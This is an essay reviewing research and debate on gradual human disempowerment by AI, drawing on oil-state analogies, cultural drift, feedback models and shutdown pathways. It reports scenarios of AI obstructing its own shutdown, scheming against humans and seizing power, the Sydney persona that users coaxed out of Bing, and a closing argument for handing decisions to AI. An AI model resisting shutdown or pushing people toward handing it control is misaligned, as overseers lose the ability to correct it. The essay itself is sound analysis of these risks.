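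Public schooling developed differently in the United States. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's later book, points out that almost all white men could vote by the 1830s, when the movement for public schools took off. After the Civil War, newly enfranchised Black Americans pressed Southern states into founding school systems. Votes led to schools in both cases, which is some evidence that explicit influence can get results without the threat of revolt.

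### What oil money does to governments

Rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, offer a more modern test. They need their citizens' taxes less than other states do. If depending on their citizens makes governments responsive, rentier states should be less democratic.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports went with authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but other commodities did not. Ross found at least limited support for each of three explanations:

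- **Buying peace.** Governments with oil money can tax people lightly and hand out favours, so people make fewer demands.
- **Repression.** The same money pays for police and soldiers.
- **Stunted social change.** Growth from oil doesn't bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy.

Only the part about light taxes bears directly on the dependence thesis, and Ross quotes a sceptic about it, the political scientist John Waterbury. Waterbury saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led to demands for accountability. Harsh taxes there produced revolts, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy.

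Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected to comparing oil states with other countries. An oil state may be undemocratic for reasons older than its oil, and a comparison with Denmark won't reveal that. They instead followed countries over time, with data reaching back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for oil and minerals to hold back democracy.

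Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalyzed the data in *The Big Oil Change*. They point out that countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. They count a country as a significant producer if its output is worth at least $100 per person a year, in 2007 dollars. No country qualified before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 per person.

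Andersen and Ross think the difference lies in who got the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then, mostly in the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. This is the best support for the dependence thesis in the research on oil, because the curse appeared when rulers began to live off the revenue. It isn't a clean test, since oil prices also soared in the 1970s, and rulers might have used any windfall that large to entrench themselves.

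The curse did not affect every oil producer, either. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies around the end of the century despite their oil. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find that oil producers in Latin America democratised while those in the Middle East stayed autocratic. They think any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped some new democracies to last. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and still found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide, though it varied considerably between regions and institutions. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concluded more narrowly that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. The evidence for that is fairly good, but it is much less clear that oil money turns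 democracies into dictatorships.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the oil analogy to AI. They argue that powerful organisations look after people either because people bring in taxes and profits or because people could remove them from power. An organisation that gets its income from AI loses the financial reason. The title refers to the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people. A government might still tax AI companies heavily, but it would gain nothing by spending the proceeds on schools.

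Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than oil's. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, whereas AI and robots might eventually do both. Oil also runs out, or demand for it falls, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. Saudi Arabia has tried to attract other businesses while also changing its treatment of women. A state living off AI would have no such deadline. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

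But people in different oil autocracies have fared very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, down from 263. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt pushed some rulers, especially Oman's, to build a welfare state.

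This is the bargaining model without the vote. Oman's sultan didn't need to tax his people, but he had reason to fear them, and they got hospitals. Drago and Laine doubt that such bargaining would work against a state with advanced AI. Rulers could return to repression once their people were no longer a threat, and surveillance and cheap armed drones might end that threat permanently. If Drago and Laine are right, automated security forces are a greater danger to people than a state that no longer needs their taxes, because rulers' fear has sometimes protected people even when their taxes weren't needed.

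The analogy is weak in other places. Oil money did its political damage once governments collected it, but AI profits go first to private companies. That looks more like the oil industry before the 1970s, when Andersen and Ross find no resource curse. Unlike a sultan who depends on nobody, the government would depend heavily on a few companies, which is a problem of power concentration. It would resemble an oil state if it nationalised those companies or taxed them heavily, which unfortunately it might have to do to support people who had lost their wages.

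Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners, so a poor population at home doesn't hurt their sales. AI companies have many customers at home, and a government that let its citizens become poor would shrink its own tax base. Drago and Laine reply that companies could eventually trade with each other and with governments, leaving out ordinary consumers. That could happen, but nobody has seen such an economy, and oil states provide no evidence for it. Software is also easy to copy, unlike an oilfield, and if capable AI spread widely, citizens might become harder for rulers to control.

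The most encouraging oil state is Norway, where petroleum provides about 30% of government revenue and the public has shared in the wealth, partly through a national fund. Its success may be hard to copy. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who explains that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, an honest civil service and a press that monitored them. Having a strong democracy before finding oil seems to matter in other countries too. *Oil Discoveries and Democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, compares each of 12 countries whose oil discoveries peaked from the 1970s onwards with a weighted mix of similar countries that made no such finds. Most ended up less democratic than their comparison group, but countries that were already highly democratic did not.

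Rich democracies are in Norway's position with respect to AI, which is a good reason to doubt that they would slide into autocracy just because their tax base changed. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, offices and army. Its institutions have coped with a government that needs its citizens somewhat less, but no democracy has yet had a government that hardly needs its citizens at all.

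## Could losses in one area spread and become permanent?

Culture has depended on people even more than states and economies have. A government can fund itself from oil with few workers, but until recently a belief or custom could spread only if people remembered it and passed it on. Researchers who study cultural evolution treat ideas as variants that compete for followers, and an idea that badly harms its followers tends to lose them. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, could grow only by recruiting outsiders, and they have dwindled from several thousand members to a handful.

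This limit on harmful ideas is weak. For an idea to last, the people who held it had to stay alive and productive, but they didn't have to be happy or free. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, but their families survived and kept the custom going. Davidson, who disputes much of the rest of the argument, accepts that the limit has mattered and that it would no longer hold once nobody needed human labour. A group with self-destructive beliefs could keep prospering if machines did its work.

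### How AI could change what spreads

The printing press could only copy what people wrote, but AI can now write stories, choose which ones people see and discuss them afterwards. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers AI's part in discussion the most profound change, because people work out what they value by talking to each other, and an AI companion or therapist takes another person's place in that conversation. *Cognition spaces* (2026) argues that machines can easily copy ideas and pass them back to people, so an idea may spread without benefiting the people who hold it.

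Sahoo's example is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Nobody had programmed the persona, but users coaxed it out, journalists wrote about it, and their articles probably became training material for later models. Researchers then found they could easily prompt other companies' models into behaving like Sydney. Sahoo describes this as a cultural strain that spread without human carriers. That is an overstatement, because people did the coaxing and much of the writing, but the persona could survive without anybody believing in it or wanting to live by it.

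The evidence on how AI systems choose is better. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which Kulveit co-wrote, Laurito and colleagues had language models pick between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the raw counts. The models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges preferred them 36% of the time. Żatuchin found no sign that models favoured their own prose over other models', and they seemed to share a preference for machine-written text.

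*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which search systems showed a similar preference. The preference also extends to images and video. The models in Laurito's experiment are old, and the order of the two texts often affected their choices, so the exact figures may not hold today. But if shops let systems like these choose, a trader who writes her own adverts will lose sales to one who has AI write them, even if human customers prefer hers.

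Ideas might also evolve among AI systems without any people involved, but a large early test found little sign of it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network with about 2.6 million registered AI agents. The agents posted and commented in huge numbers but barely influenced each other. They ignored feedback, and no agent stayed influential for long. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared memory. Shared memory may be easy to add, since *Interactive Alignment* (2026) cites reports of agents that used a message board to pass goals and techniques on to later agents.

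Machine-made ideas can also be good for people. In an experiment by Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, people learned strategies that a machine had discovered, kept using them and passed them on when the strategies were non-trivial, learnable and clearly better than the alternatives. Human Go players have become more inventive since AI programs showed them new moves, according to work cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026). But Go players can judge a new opening by their results, while people have no such score for a change in their idea of a good life.

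### Would consumers still decide?

Davidson thinks people would keep control of culture by paying for it. AI systems may supply most of what people read and watch, but if people still have the money, they decide what sells. He concedes that some products, such as TikTok, exploit psychological weaknesses. But he expects pressure against such products, because people who fall for them will visibly do badly, while those who choose better will gain status and be imitated. He expects the same pressure to affect the culture that AI systems make for each other, since customers will avoid systems that turn out to be bad for them.

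Kulveit replies that this takes people's preferences as given, as economic models usually do. Preferences come largely from culture, so whoever makes most of the culture also shapes what customers ask for, even without being rich. He points to anonymous accounts on X, run from India and Pakistan by people who live off small payments for their posts. He thinks these accounts influence right-wing debate in America and even the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running them.

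Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that make culture. Duvenaud was not reassured, because people already own the businesses that make clickbait, and a company that earns money from attention will use its AI to attract more attention.

A reader of the exchange was more hopeful. The reader suggested that the French court read Voltaire despite his politics because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. If AI makes witty writing cheap to produce, groups that defend human interests could pay for 1% of all content and still match the quality of the rest. That would help only if the systems that choose what people see showed them that content.

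Neither side has much evidence. Researchers have measured how much AI shifts opinions in experiments, but not how growing up with it affects what people want. Kulveit is surely right that culture shapes preferences, but people can disapprove of their own wants, so they aren't necessarily helpless. For example, parents who can't put down their phones still try to limit their children's use.

Sahoo goes further than Kulveit and calls cultural loss "self-concealing". People notice when they lose a job, but if a culture changes what they want, they may not feel they have lost anything. This would be a serious problem for campaigns, which need people with a grievance. It also makes the claim hard to test, because contented people would count as evidence for it. Most people today don't mourn their great-grandparents' values, and many of those values were worth losing. To tell harm from ordinary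 change, people would have to agree on a standard beforehand, such as whether they still have friends or can still leave a service they dislike.

### How one loss could cause another

Davidson's answer about culture depends on people keeping their money. Whether they keep it depends partly on the state, and what the state does depends partly on what voters believe. Kulveit and colleagues think these connections would spread the damage in three ways.

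Influence in one area can work against people in another. An AI company can spend its profits on lobbyists, and on films and articles that make automation look inevitable. Rich companies have always done this, but they used to face workers who could stop production.

A remedy can also shift the burden from one system to another. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares this to the street con in which a pea is moved between cups. When he tells people that workers may lose their wages, they say the state will redistribute income. When he says the state may lose interest in its citizens, they say democratic institutions and cultural values will prevent it. When he says culture may drift too, they look for an economic or political solution. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, and hears them most often from specialists in a single field, who assume the other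 systems will keep working.

State-paid income is an example. Suppose the labour share in the economy of 100 has fallen to 10%, and two of the ten households own all the capital. Those two receive 45 each from it, and every household earns 1 in wages. To bring the other eight back to the 6 they used to earn, the state must pay each of them 5. That costs 40, or about 44% of all income from capital.

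The eight households are then no poorer than before, but the 6 that each receives used to come from employers who needed their work. Now five sixths of it comes from a government that needs only their votes. The government raises that money from two households that would each gain 20 a year if the payments stopped, and that can afford to spend a good deal on persuading voters that the payments are wasteful. This makes the economic problem a political one, and solving it depends on what people believe.

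The payments could still last. Many countries have paid state pensions for generations, though their economies needed workers throughout. Davidson suggests that the state could instead give people capital to live off. They would no longer depend on a yearly decision to pay them, but they would still need the state to protect their property.

The same incentives act on the economy, the state and culture. A factory, a ministry and a newspaper can each save money by replacing people with AI, and they would probably do it in the same years. Suppose people have three safeguards, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. All three would fail together one time in a thousand if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if a single cause produced them all.

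### Why would the links push downward?

The same connections could keep a good situation good. People with money can support newspapers and parties that protect their money. One of Kulveit's co-authors told Davidson that the links could easily work against people instead. Davidson replied that he still couldn't see from the paper why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't keep each other that way. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the outcome might depend on.

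Score people's economic influence, E, and their political influence, P, from 0 to 100. Each year, each score moves by a fifth of the difference between the other score and 50. If P is 60, for example, E gains 2 points, and if P is 40, E loses 2. Automation also takes c points from both scores every year:

E next year = E + 0.2 × (P − 50) − c

P next year = P + 0.2 × (E − 50) − c

Without automation, c is 0, and both scores eventually rise if their average is above 50 and fall if it is below 50. If automation takes 4 points a year, the links have to add more than 4 points a year for the scores to eventually rise. This requires an average above 70, because 0.2 × (70 − 50) = 4.

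| Starting scores (E, P) | Points lost to automation each year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 60 | 0 | 89, 86 | 100, 100 |
| 70, 60 | 4 | 59, 56 | 40, 39 |
| 80, 70 | 4 | 84, 81 | 100, 100 |

A society that starts at 70 and 60 thrives without automation but declines with it, even though the links between its economy and its politics are the same, because automation has raised the threshold from 50 to 70 and the society now falls below it. A society that starts at 80 and 70 is still above the threshold and behaves as Davidson expects. Stronger links would lower the threshold. If each score moved by two fifths of the difference instead of one fifth, the threshold would be 60, and the society that starts at 70 and 60 would survive.

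Whether the declining society recovers also depends on when a campaign succeeds. Suppose a campaign stops all further losses from automation. If it does so in year 7, when the scores average about 52, the society slowly recovers. If it does so in year 8, when they average 48.5 and people still have almost half of the influence they could have, the decline continues even though its original cause has gone.

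*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* describes real cases in which each loss of power makes the next one easier to inflict. A criminal gang that is taking over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police, and the city may lose its chance to recover long before the gang controls everything. The essay separates the ability to notice a threat from the abilities to act on it and to organise others. Cultural change would mostly damage the ability to notice threats, while the loss of wages and leverage would damage the other two.

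Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond as it appears, perhaps with AI's help. In the example, people would have to recognise the decline by year 7, when both scores are still above 50 and many would say things were fine.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that people fight back harder as they lose more. A comment on *Disempowerment spirals* objects that the public already distrusts AI and will probably react once AI's power is obvious. A strong enough reaction could stop the decline well before people lose all their power.

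Nobody knows the starting scores of a real society either. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume a society healthy enough to notice and correct its mistakes. A society whose citizens already can't agree on basic facts may start closer to the threshold than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, or below it.

### What could make the loss permanent?

The most obvious way to reverse a loss of influence to AI is to switch the AI off. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) asks how people could lose their influence permanently even if developers knew how to build AI that shuts down when asked and doesn't resist. The post describes eight pathways in three groups. Principal-driven pathways start with the people who control the off-switch, such as company directors and ministers. Alignment-driven pathways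 start with what AI systems are made to value or obey, and system-driven pathways start with the pressures around both the people and the AI systems.

| Group | Pathway | How people could lose the ability to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-driven | Power concentrates in a few people | Automation leaves a small group with nothing to fear from strikes, protests or mutinies |
| Principal-driven | Those people hand power over voluntarily | They come to see shutdown as killing, prefer an AI heir, or fear that hackers or rivals will misuse the switch |
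| Alignment-driven | Power-seeking AI takes over anyway | Somebody builds it under competitive pressure, or systems that happen to obstruct their own shutdown outlast the others |
| Alignment-driven | Legal lock-in | Legislatures give AI systems a right not to be shut down, or property and votes |
| Alignment-driven | AI-driven culture changes values | AI systems and people come to approve of AI rule, and systems that avoid shutdown have longer to spread their views |
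| System-driven | Shutdown costs too much | People can no longer run essential services without AI |
| System-driven | Using a veto is uncompetitive | Organisations that overrule their AI lose out to those that don't |
| System-driven | People never coordinate well enough | Each group waits for others to switch off first |

Some of these pathways are weaker than others. If a few people end up with power, humans are still in charge, and humanity as a whole loses control only if those few give it up or lose out to fully automated rivals. A voluntary handover would have to appeal to nearly everyone who controls an important switch. The takeover pathway requires somebody to build AI that won't shut down, which largely abandons the assumption that makes the post interesting.

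A legislature can repeal the laws behind a legal lock-in, but GideonF argues that companies may by then have built systems with no off-switch, and a repeal wouldn't add one. However, some writers think legal rights for AI would protect people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law would trap people and AI systems with conflicting goals in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses letting AI systems own themselves and make contracts, so that they live under the law instead of fighting to escape control. People could still keep an off-switch for AI systems that had only the right to make contracts, but presumably not for systems that owned themselves.

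The strongest pathways are the disruption caused by shutting a system down and the competitive disadvantage of using a veto, because neither needs anyone to want AI rule or any AI system to misbehave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how an organisation could keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, yet be unable to do it because it has no workable alternative. Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid and favours data centres over homes, which does the public 2 units of harm a year. If nobody else can run the grid, switching the system off causes 30 units of harm, which the public needs 15 years to recoup, so a minister who faces an election in four years will leave it on.

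If the grid operator had kept trained engineers and rehearsed a manual fallback, the disruption might cost only 5, and the public would recoup it in two and a half years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends such precautions. But they cost money every year and look like waste until somebody needs them, so a company under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to drop them. GideonF also expects those who profit from the system to lobby for keeping it and to play up the dangers of switching it off.

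The better the AI's decisions are, the sooner a veto becomes too expensive to use. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One always follows its AI's advice and grows by 10% a year, while the other sometimes overrules it and grows by 8%. After 20 years, the second company still has 41% of their combined business, which leaves a government plenty of time to step in. If the first company grows by 20% a year and the second by 10%, the second company's share falls to 15% over the same period. Directors who expect this may keep their veto but never use it.

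Coordination would solve only one of these problems. If every company agreed to overrule its AI in the same circumstances, none would lose business to a rival by doing so. GideonF accepts that automated organisations could continue indefinitely without making the loss permanent, as long as people could still act together. But agreement wouldn't make people less dependent on the systems. If every grid operator switched off its AI in the same week, the disruption would be far worse than if only one did.

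An off-switch by itself also gives most people very little influence, because it belongs to somebody else. One reader of GideonF's post pointed out that even today a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably get a company to turn off a particular data centre. Another replied that a supermajority could do it by passing a law, if it cared enough and included people with power.

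## Does the argument hold if AI does what its owners want?

A nurse or a procurement clerk could lose influence to an AI system, but it is harder to see how a president or the head of an AI company would lose influence if the systems did what that person wanted.

Davidson rests his main objection on this difference. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with nearly all the power. He accepts that well-aligned AI could in principle disempower everybody, but guesses that this is only a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports his estimate of about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over 30 years. Coups are only one route to power concentration, so that figure isn't a forecast for gradual disempowerment.

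Some early commenters on the original paper objected along the same lines. One thought the paper's scenario was unlikely as long as AI systems don't lie egregiously to their makers, don't get strong legal rights before people can trust their values, and don't operate in the middle of a world war. The commenter wasn't confident that these conditions would hold, and estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that AI able to replace humans would scheme against them. The commenter also agreed that if any of the conditions failed, the links between the economy, the state and culture would make it hard to restore.

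The two sides also mean different things by alignment. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He thinks people could still lose their influence to such AI. If alignment meant carrying out what humanity would want after long reflection, he would agree that the problem disappears. But they disagree about more than the definition, because Davidson accepts Kulveit's and still expects people to keep control.

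Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and goes further, expecting disempowerment by default even if developers solve alignment. In his account, owners who let their AI act unsupervised do better than owners who don't, so disempowerment can happen without any AI system disobeying, misunderstanding its instructions or conspiring with other systems.

### Would good advice be enough?

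Leaders with aligned AI could ask it what is likely to happen. If it told a company's directors that a planned reorganisation would leave them powerless, they would presumably choose another plan out of self-interest, which wouldn't require cooperating with anyone.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud calls such advice the biggest reason for hope but doubts it is enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they may have before the First World War. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AI that is fully on their side. Nearly everyone wants AI to refuse to help terrorists, and a nervous government could make it refuse to help organise an effective protest too. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else had "hobbled civilian versions". Citizens could plausibly lose power this way, but their leaders would keep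 it, which supports Davidson's view that power concentration is the likelier danger.

Leaders might also ignore good advice. One commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world, who would have told him that price controls would harm Venezuela. The commenter also said that the American officials who blocked early COVID testing had clever people to ask, but junior officials wanted to know the standard procedure and senior ones wanted to know how to avoid embarrassment. An AI adviser could have answered both questions perfectly without getting anyone tested. These examples illustrate bad policy better than they illustrate leaders losing power, since Chávez damaged the economy but stayed in office until he died.

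If only a few people listened to their AI advisers, those people could still protect their own money and influence, so humanity would lose a great deal but not everything. But a few people listening isn't enough when safety depends on an agreement. If half the world's governments let AI advisers negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse to take part, the race between them continues.

### Could a few leaders agree?

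Davidson thinks an agreement would be fairly easy because a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and a few companies make the important decisions. Perhaps dozens of people would have to cooperate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish cheating. The AI market is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through direct software connections.

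David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, replies that even a few parties can fail to agree, because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperating. A leader might also accept a bargain that benefits him at first, such as being rich and powerful for a century and then letting an AI system take over. Leaders who refused such bargains would have to compete with those who accepted, and might not survive long enough to benefit from refusing. Davidson objects that this must involve misaligned AI, since a leader could otherwise hand over to a system that went on representing his interests. Krueger disagrees, saying that the system would do what the leader asked, but the leader would be asking for the wrong thing.

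Krueger also offers a simple model with two teams, each made up of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. Krueger predicts that Team A survives, with its humans no longer in control.

A sceptical commenter answered that human control needn't cost much. If B's AI is aligned, it can pursue power exactly as A's does, spend a sliver of its resources on keeping its humans alive, and let them decide how to use the winnings. B would then win almost half the time. If nobody has solved alignment, B must pause to work on it. The commenter supposed that B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and that a month's work gives it an even chance of success. B then has to start more than a month ahead, which has a probability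 of 2/6, and the work has to succeed. Its chance of winning with humans in charge is therefore

2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

That is a third of its original chance, a large loss, but B suffers it only once. Krueger expects the loss to recur. Suppose the teams start out equal and both survive. If B loses a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as A, it keeps 47% of their combined resources indefinitely. If B instead grows by 8% a year while A grows by 10%, like the company that sometimes overruled its AI, its share falls to 14% after a century.

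Which of these is more realistic depends on what staying in charge involves. People who approve every decision slow their organisation down, and Krueger thinks no firm could wait hours for a human meeting that AI can simulate in seconds. They would slow it down very little if they only set the goals and collected the results, provided they could trust the AI with everything in between.

Even a successful agreement among leaders might not help most people. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe "Plan A", a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI down, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Under it, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Most people would lose the implicit influence that comes from being needed, and would depend on the agreement's provisions for spreading power.

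### Should people wait and see?

Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to respond. A coup or an AI takeover is more urgent, since by the time it is obvious, it may be too late to stop.

But Mowshowitz expects "gradual" disempowerment to take only a matter of years, and he separates the final harm from the point after which people can no longer prevent it. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who thought human extinction was 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5. If the gap is that large, people who wait for serious harm before acting will be too late to prevent the final harm.

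People may also lose the ability to respond, like the officials who could no longer judge a tender unaided. Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which each delegation weakens people's judgement and so makes the next one look sensible, until they can't contest the AI's decisions at all. This isn't inevitable. Airline pilots still practise flying by hand, even though the autopilot does most of the flying, because regulators and airlines insist on it. Somebody has to require this kind of practice before people lose the skill.

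Duvenaud adds that people now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. Advanced AI might make agreements much easier to reach and enforce, but by then people may have little say in the terms. He also expects the slow loss of influence to make a fast loss, such as a coup, easier. Today, if someone announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know to find out whether it's true. If a few administrators controlled a robot army, a coup would no longer need soldiers' consent. Davidson worries most about coups, and they could become more likely during the years he would spend waiting.

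His advice makes sense for detailed remedies, such as the right tax rate on AI profits in 2040. It makes much less sense for keeping staff who can run a service without AI or keeping the army from depending on a few people, because both get harder to restore over time.

### Would better AI fix what is left?

Davidson doubts that AI systems could remain mostly well behaved but still serve people's interests imperfectly for long. Developers could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Either the systems would be good enough to improve their successors, which would improve the next generation in turn, or they would be bad enough to sabotage the work, which brings back the familiar danger of AI seizing power.

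Krueger expects alignment to remain imperfect because competition discourages safety. A company might know how to build a fully aligned system and still sell a less aligned one that performs better. Even a perfectly aligned system would need expensive testing before anyone had good reason to trust it, and companies that skipped the tests would get ahead. A reader sympathetic to Kulveit added that commercial pressure might produce AI that excels at most work but not at research into problems like disempowerment. That is believable, since a developer can check in minutes whether a program runs but may need decades to find out whether a reform has kept citizens powerful. Still, Davidson's argument requires only that some developers have the time and motive to do this research. If governments provided both, say by requiring the same tests of every company, much of Krueger's objection would no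 longer apply.

### Whom would a government's AI serve?

Kulveit thinks Davidson overestimates how much leaders control even now. A prime minister or chief executive often serves the organisation as much as they direct it, and receives status and money in return. He expects the AI systems that institutions build to serve the institutions' interests, even when their nominal heads would prefer otherwise. If the US government's AI served the state, officials would approve decisions they had no part in making. If it served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that change.

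Davidson asks why the people at the top wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals. He also asks why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. The sceptical commenter made a similar point about companies, which officially exist to benefit shareholders, and shareholders gain nothing by ending up powerless or dead.

Duvenaud answers with a scenario in which a government installs an AI system somewhat more capable than its officials. One faction wants the system's instructions to favour world peace and another wants them to favour the national interest, so they compromise on muddled instructions. Factions keep competing to edit these, and the system ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else permanently loses out. Although the system never disobeys anyone, the result may be one that nobody would have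 chosen.

This is believable, but somebody is still editing the instructions, so some people still have power. Kulveit's two possibilities also leave out a third. A government's AI could serve the law, as judges and civil servants should, and an elected legislature could change that law. Citizens would then keep their influence for as long as their votes decided who sat in the legislature.

### What happened to the kings?

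Kulveit uses Britain's monarchy to show that rulers can keep formal power after losing real power. The reader who brought up Charles I and James II also argued that later British kings gave up what remained of their power partly because they had seen what happened to kings who didn't. The American colonies had won their independence by war, and the French had executed Louis XVI. The equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others. That would be much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to the story Kulveit tells.

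The objection works for the big losses, but monarchs also lost a good deal of power quietly. The British monarch can still legally refuse to approve an act of parliament, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. Using that power became too risky, much as overruling a successful AI system might.

Duvenaud's better example is the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see the factories being built, but most of the new wealth went to other people. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. That may be too pessimistic, since some did very well out of coal and city land, but the class did lose its dominance without a revolution. So an elite can lose much of its relative power through economic change, even if it starts out rich and well connected. The power went to industrialists and voters,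 though, so neither example shows people losing power to something that isn't human.

### Davidson's own version

Davidson tried to write the most convincing version of the argument he could, and found it more persuasive than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies spread across several rival powers, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting those companies' systems. The AI doesn't seek power, but it is somewhat misaligned, and whoever uses it most freely gets ahead.

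People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They say that an AI system's own projects may be as worthwhile as theirs, or that nobody should worry about what happens in 20 years. They prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that are frank about the dangers. Careful people who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. In the end, people have to deploy AI that keeps for its own purposes more than 99% of the value it produces, because they would fall further behind with anything else.

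The leaders don't stop this, because there are hundreds of them, they distrust each other, and they aren't going to die. They also can't easily verify a deal. One country's AI would have to inspect another's training data and code, and the country being inspected would fear that the AI was a spy.

This version still relies on misaligned AI. Davidson also considered a version without it, in which companies know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, and end up deceiving themselves as well. He thinks this is coherent but not a large threat, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. He also doubts that culture would change so far while the older generation was still alive. Duvenaud replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and lose touch. He expects the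 same to happen to nearly everyone.

### Is handoff bad at all?

Davidson also objects that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are selfish and often incompetent.

Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions, and treats both as matters of degree. People hand over trust when AI systems could do them serious harm and they rely on the systems not to. A government that puts AI in charge of military equipment may already have handed over trust, even if officials still make the decisions. People can also hand over decisions without noticing. A comment on Kokotajlo's piece describes a president who makes every decision himself but bases them all on an AI system's briefings, and calls this close to a handoff "in disguise".

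In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI because developers could make it more virtuous than people, it will probably be more intelligent, and it can decide fast enough to deal with rapid technological change. He first wants the systems to show that they aren't scheming, that they reason well about ethics and that they stay open to changing their values. They should also prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. In an interview with Forethought, which hosted him as a visiting scholar, he also discussed whether people should be able to take control back.

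He answers the charge that this would disenfranchise humanity by noting that people already hand power to elected representatives. He also expects conscious digital minds to vastly outnumber humans, in which case keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than it protected. As a compromise, people could keep the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

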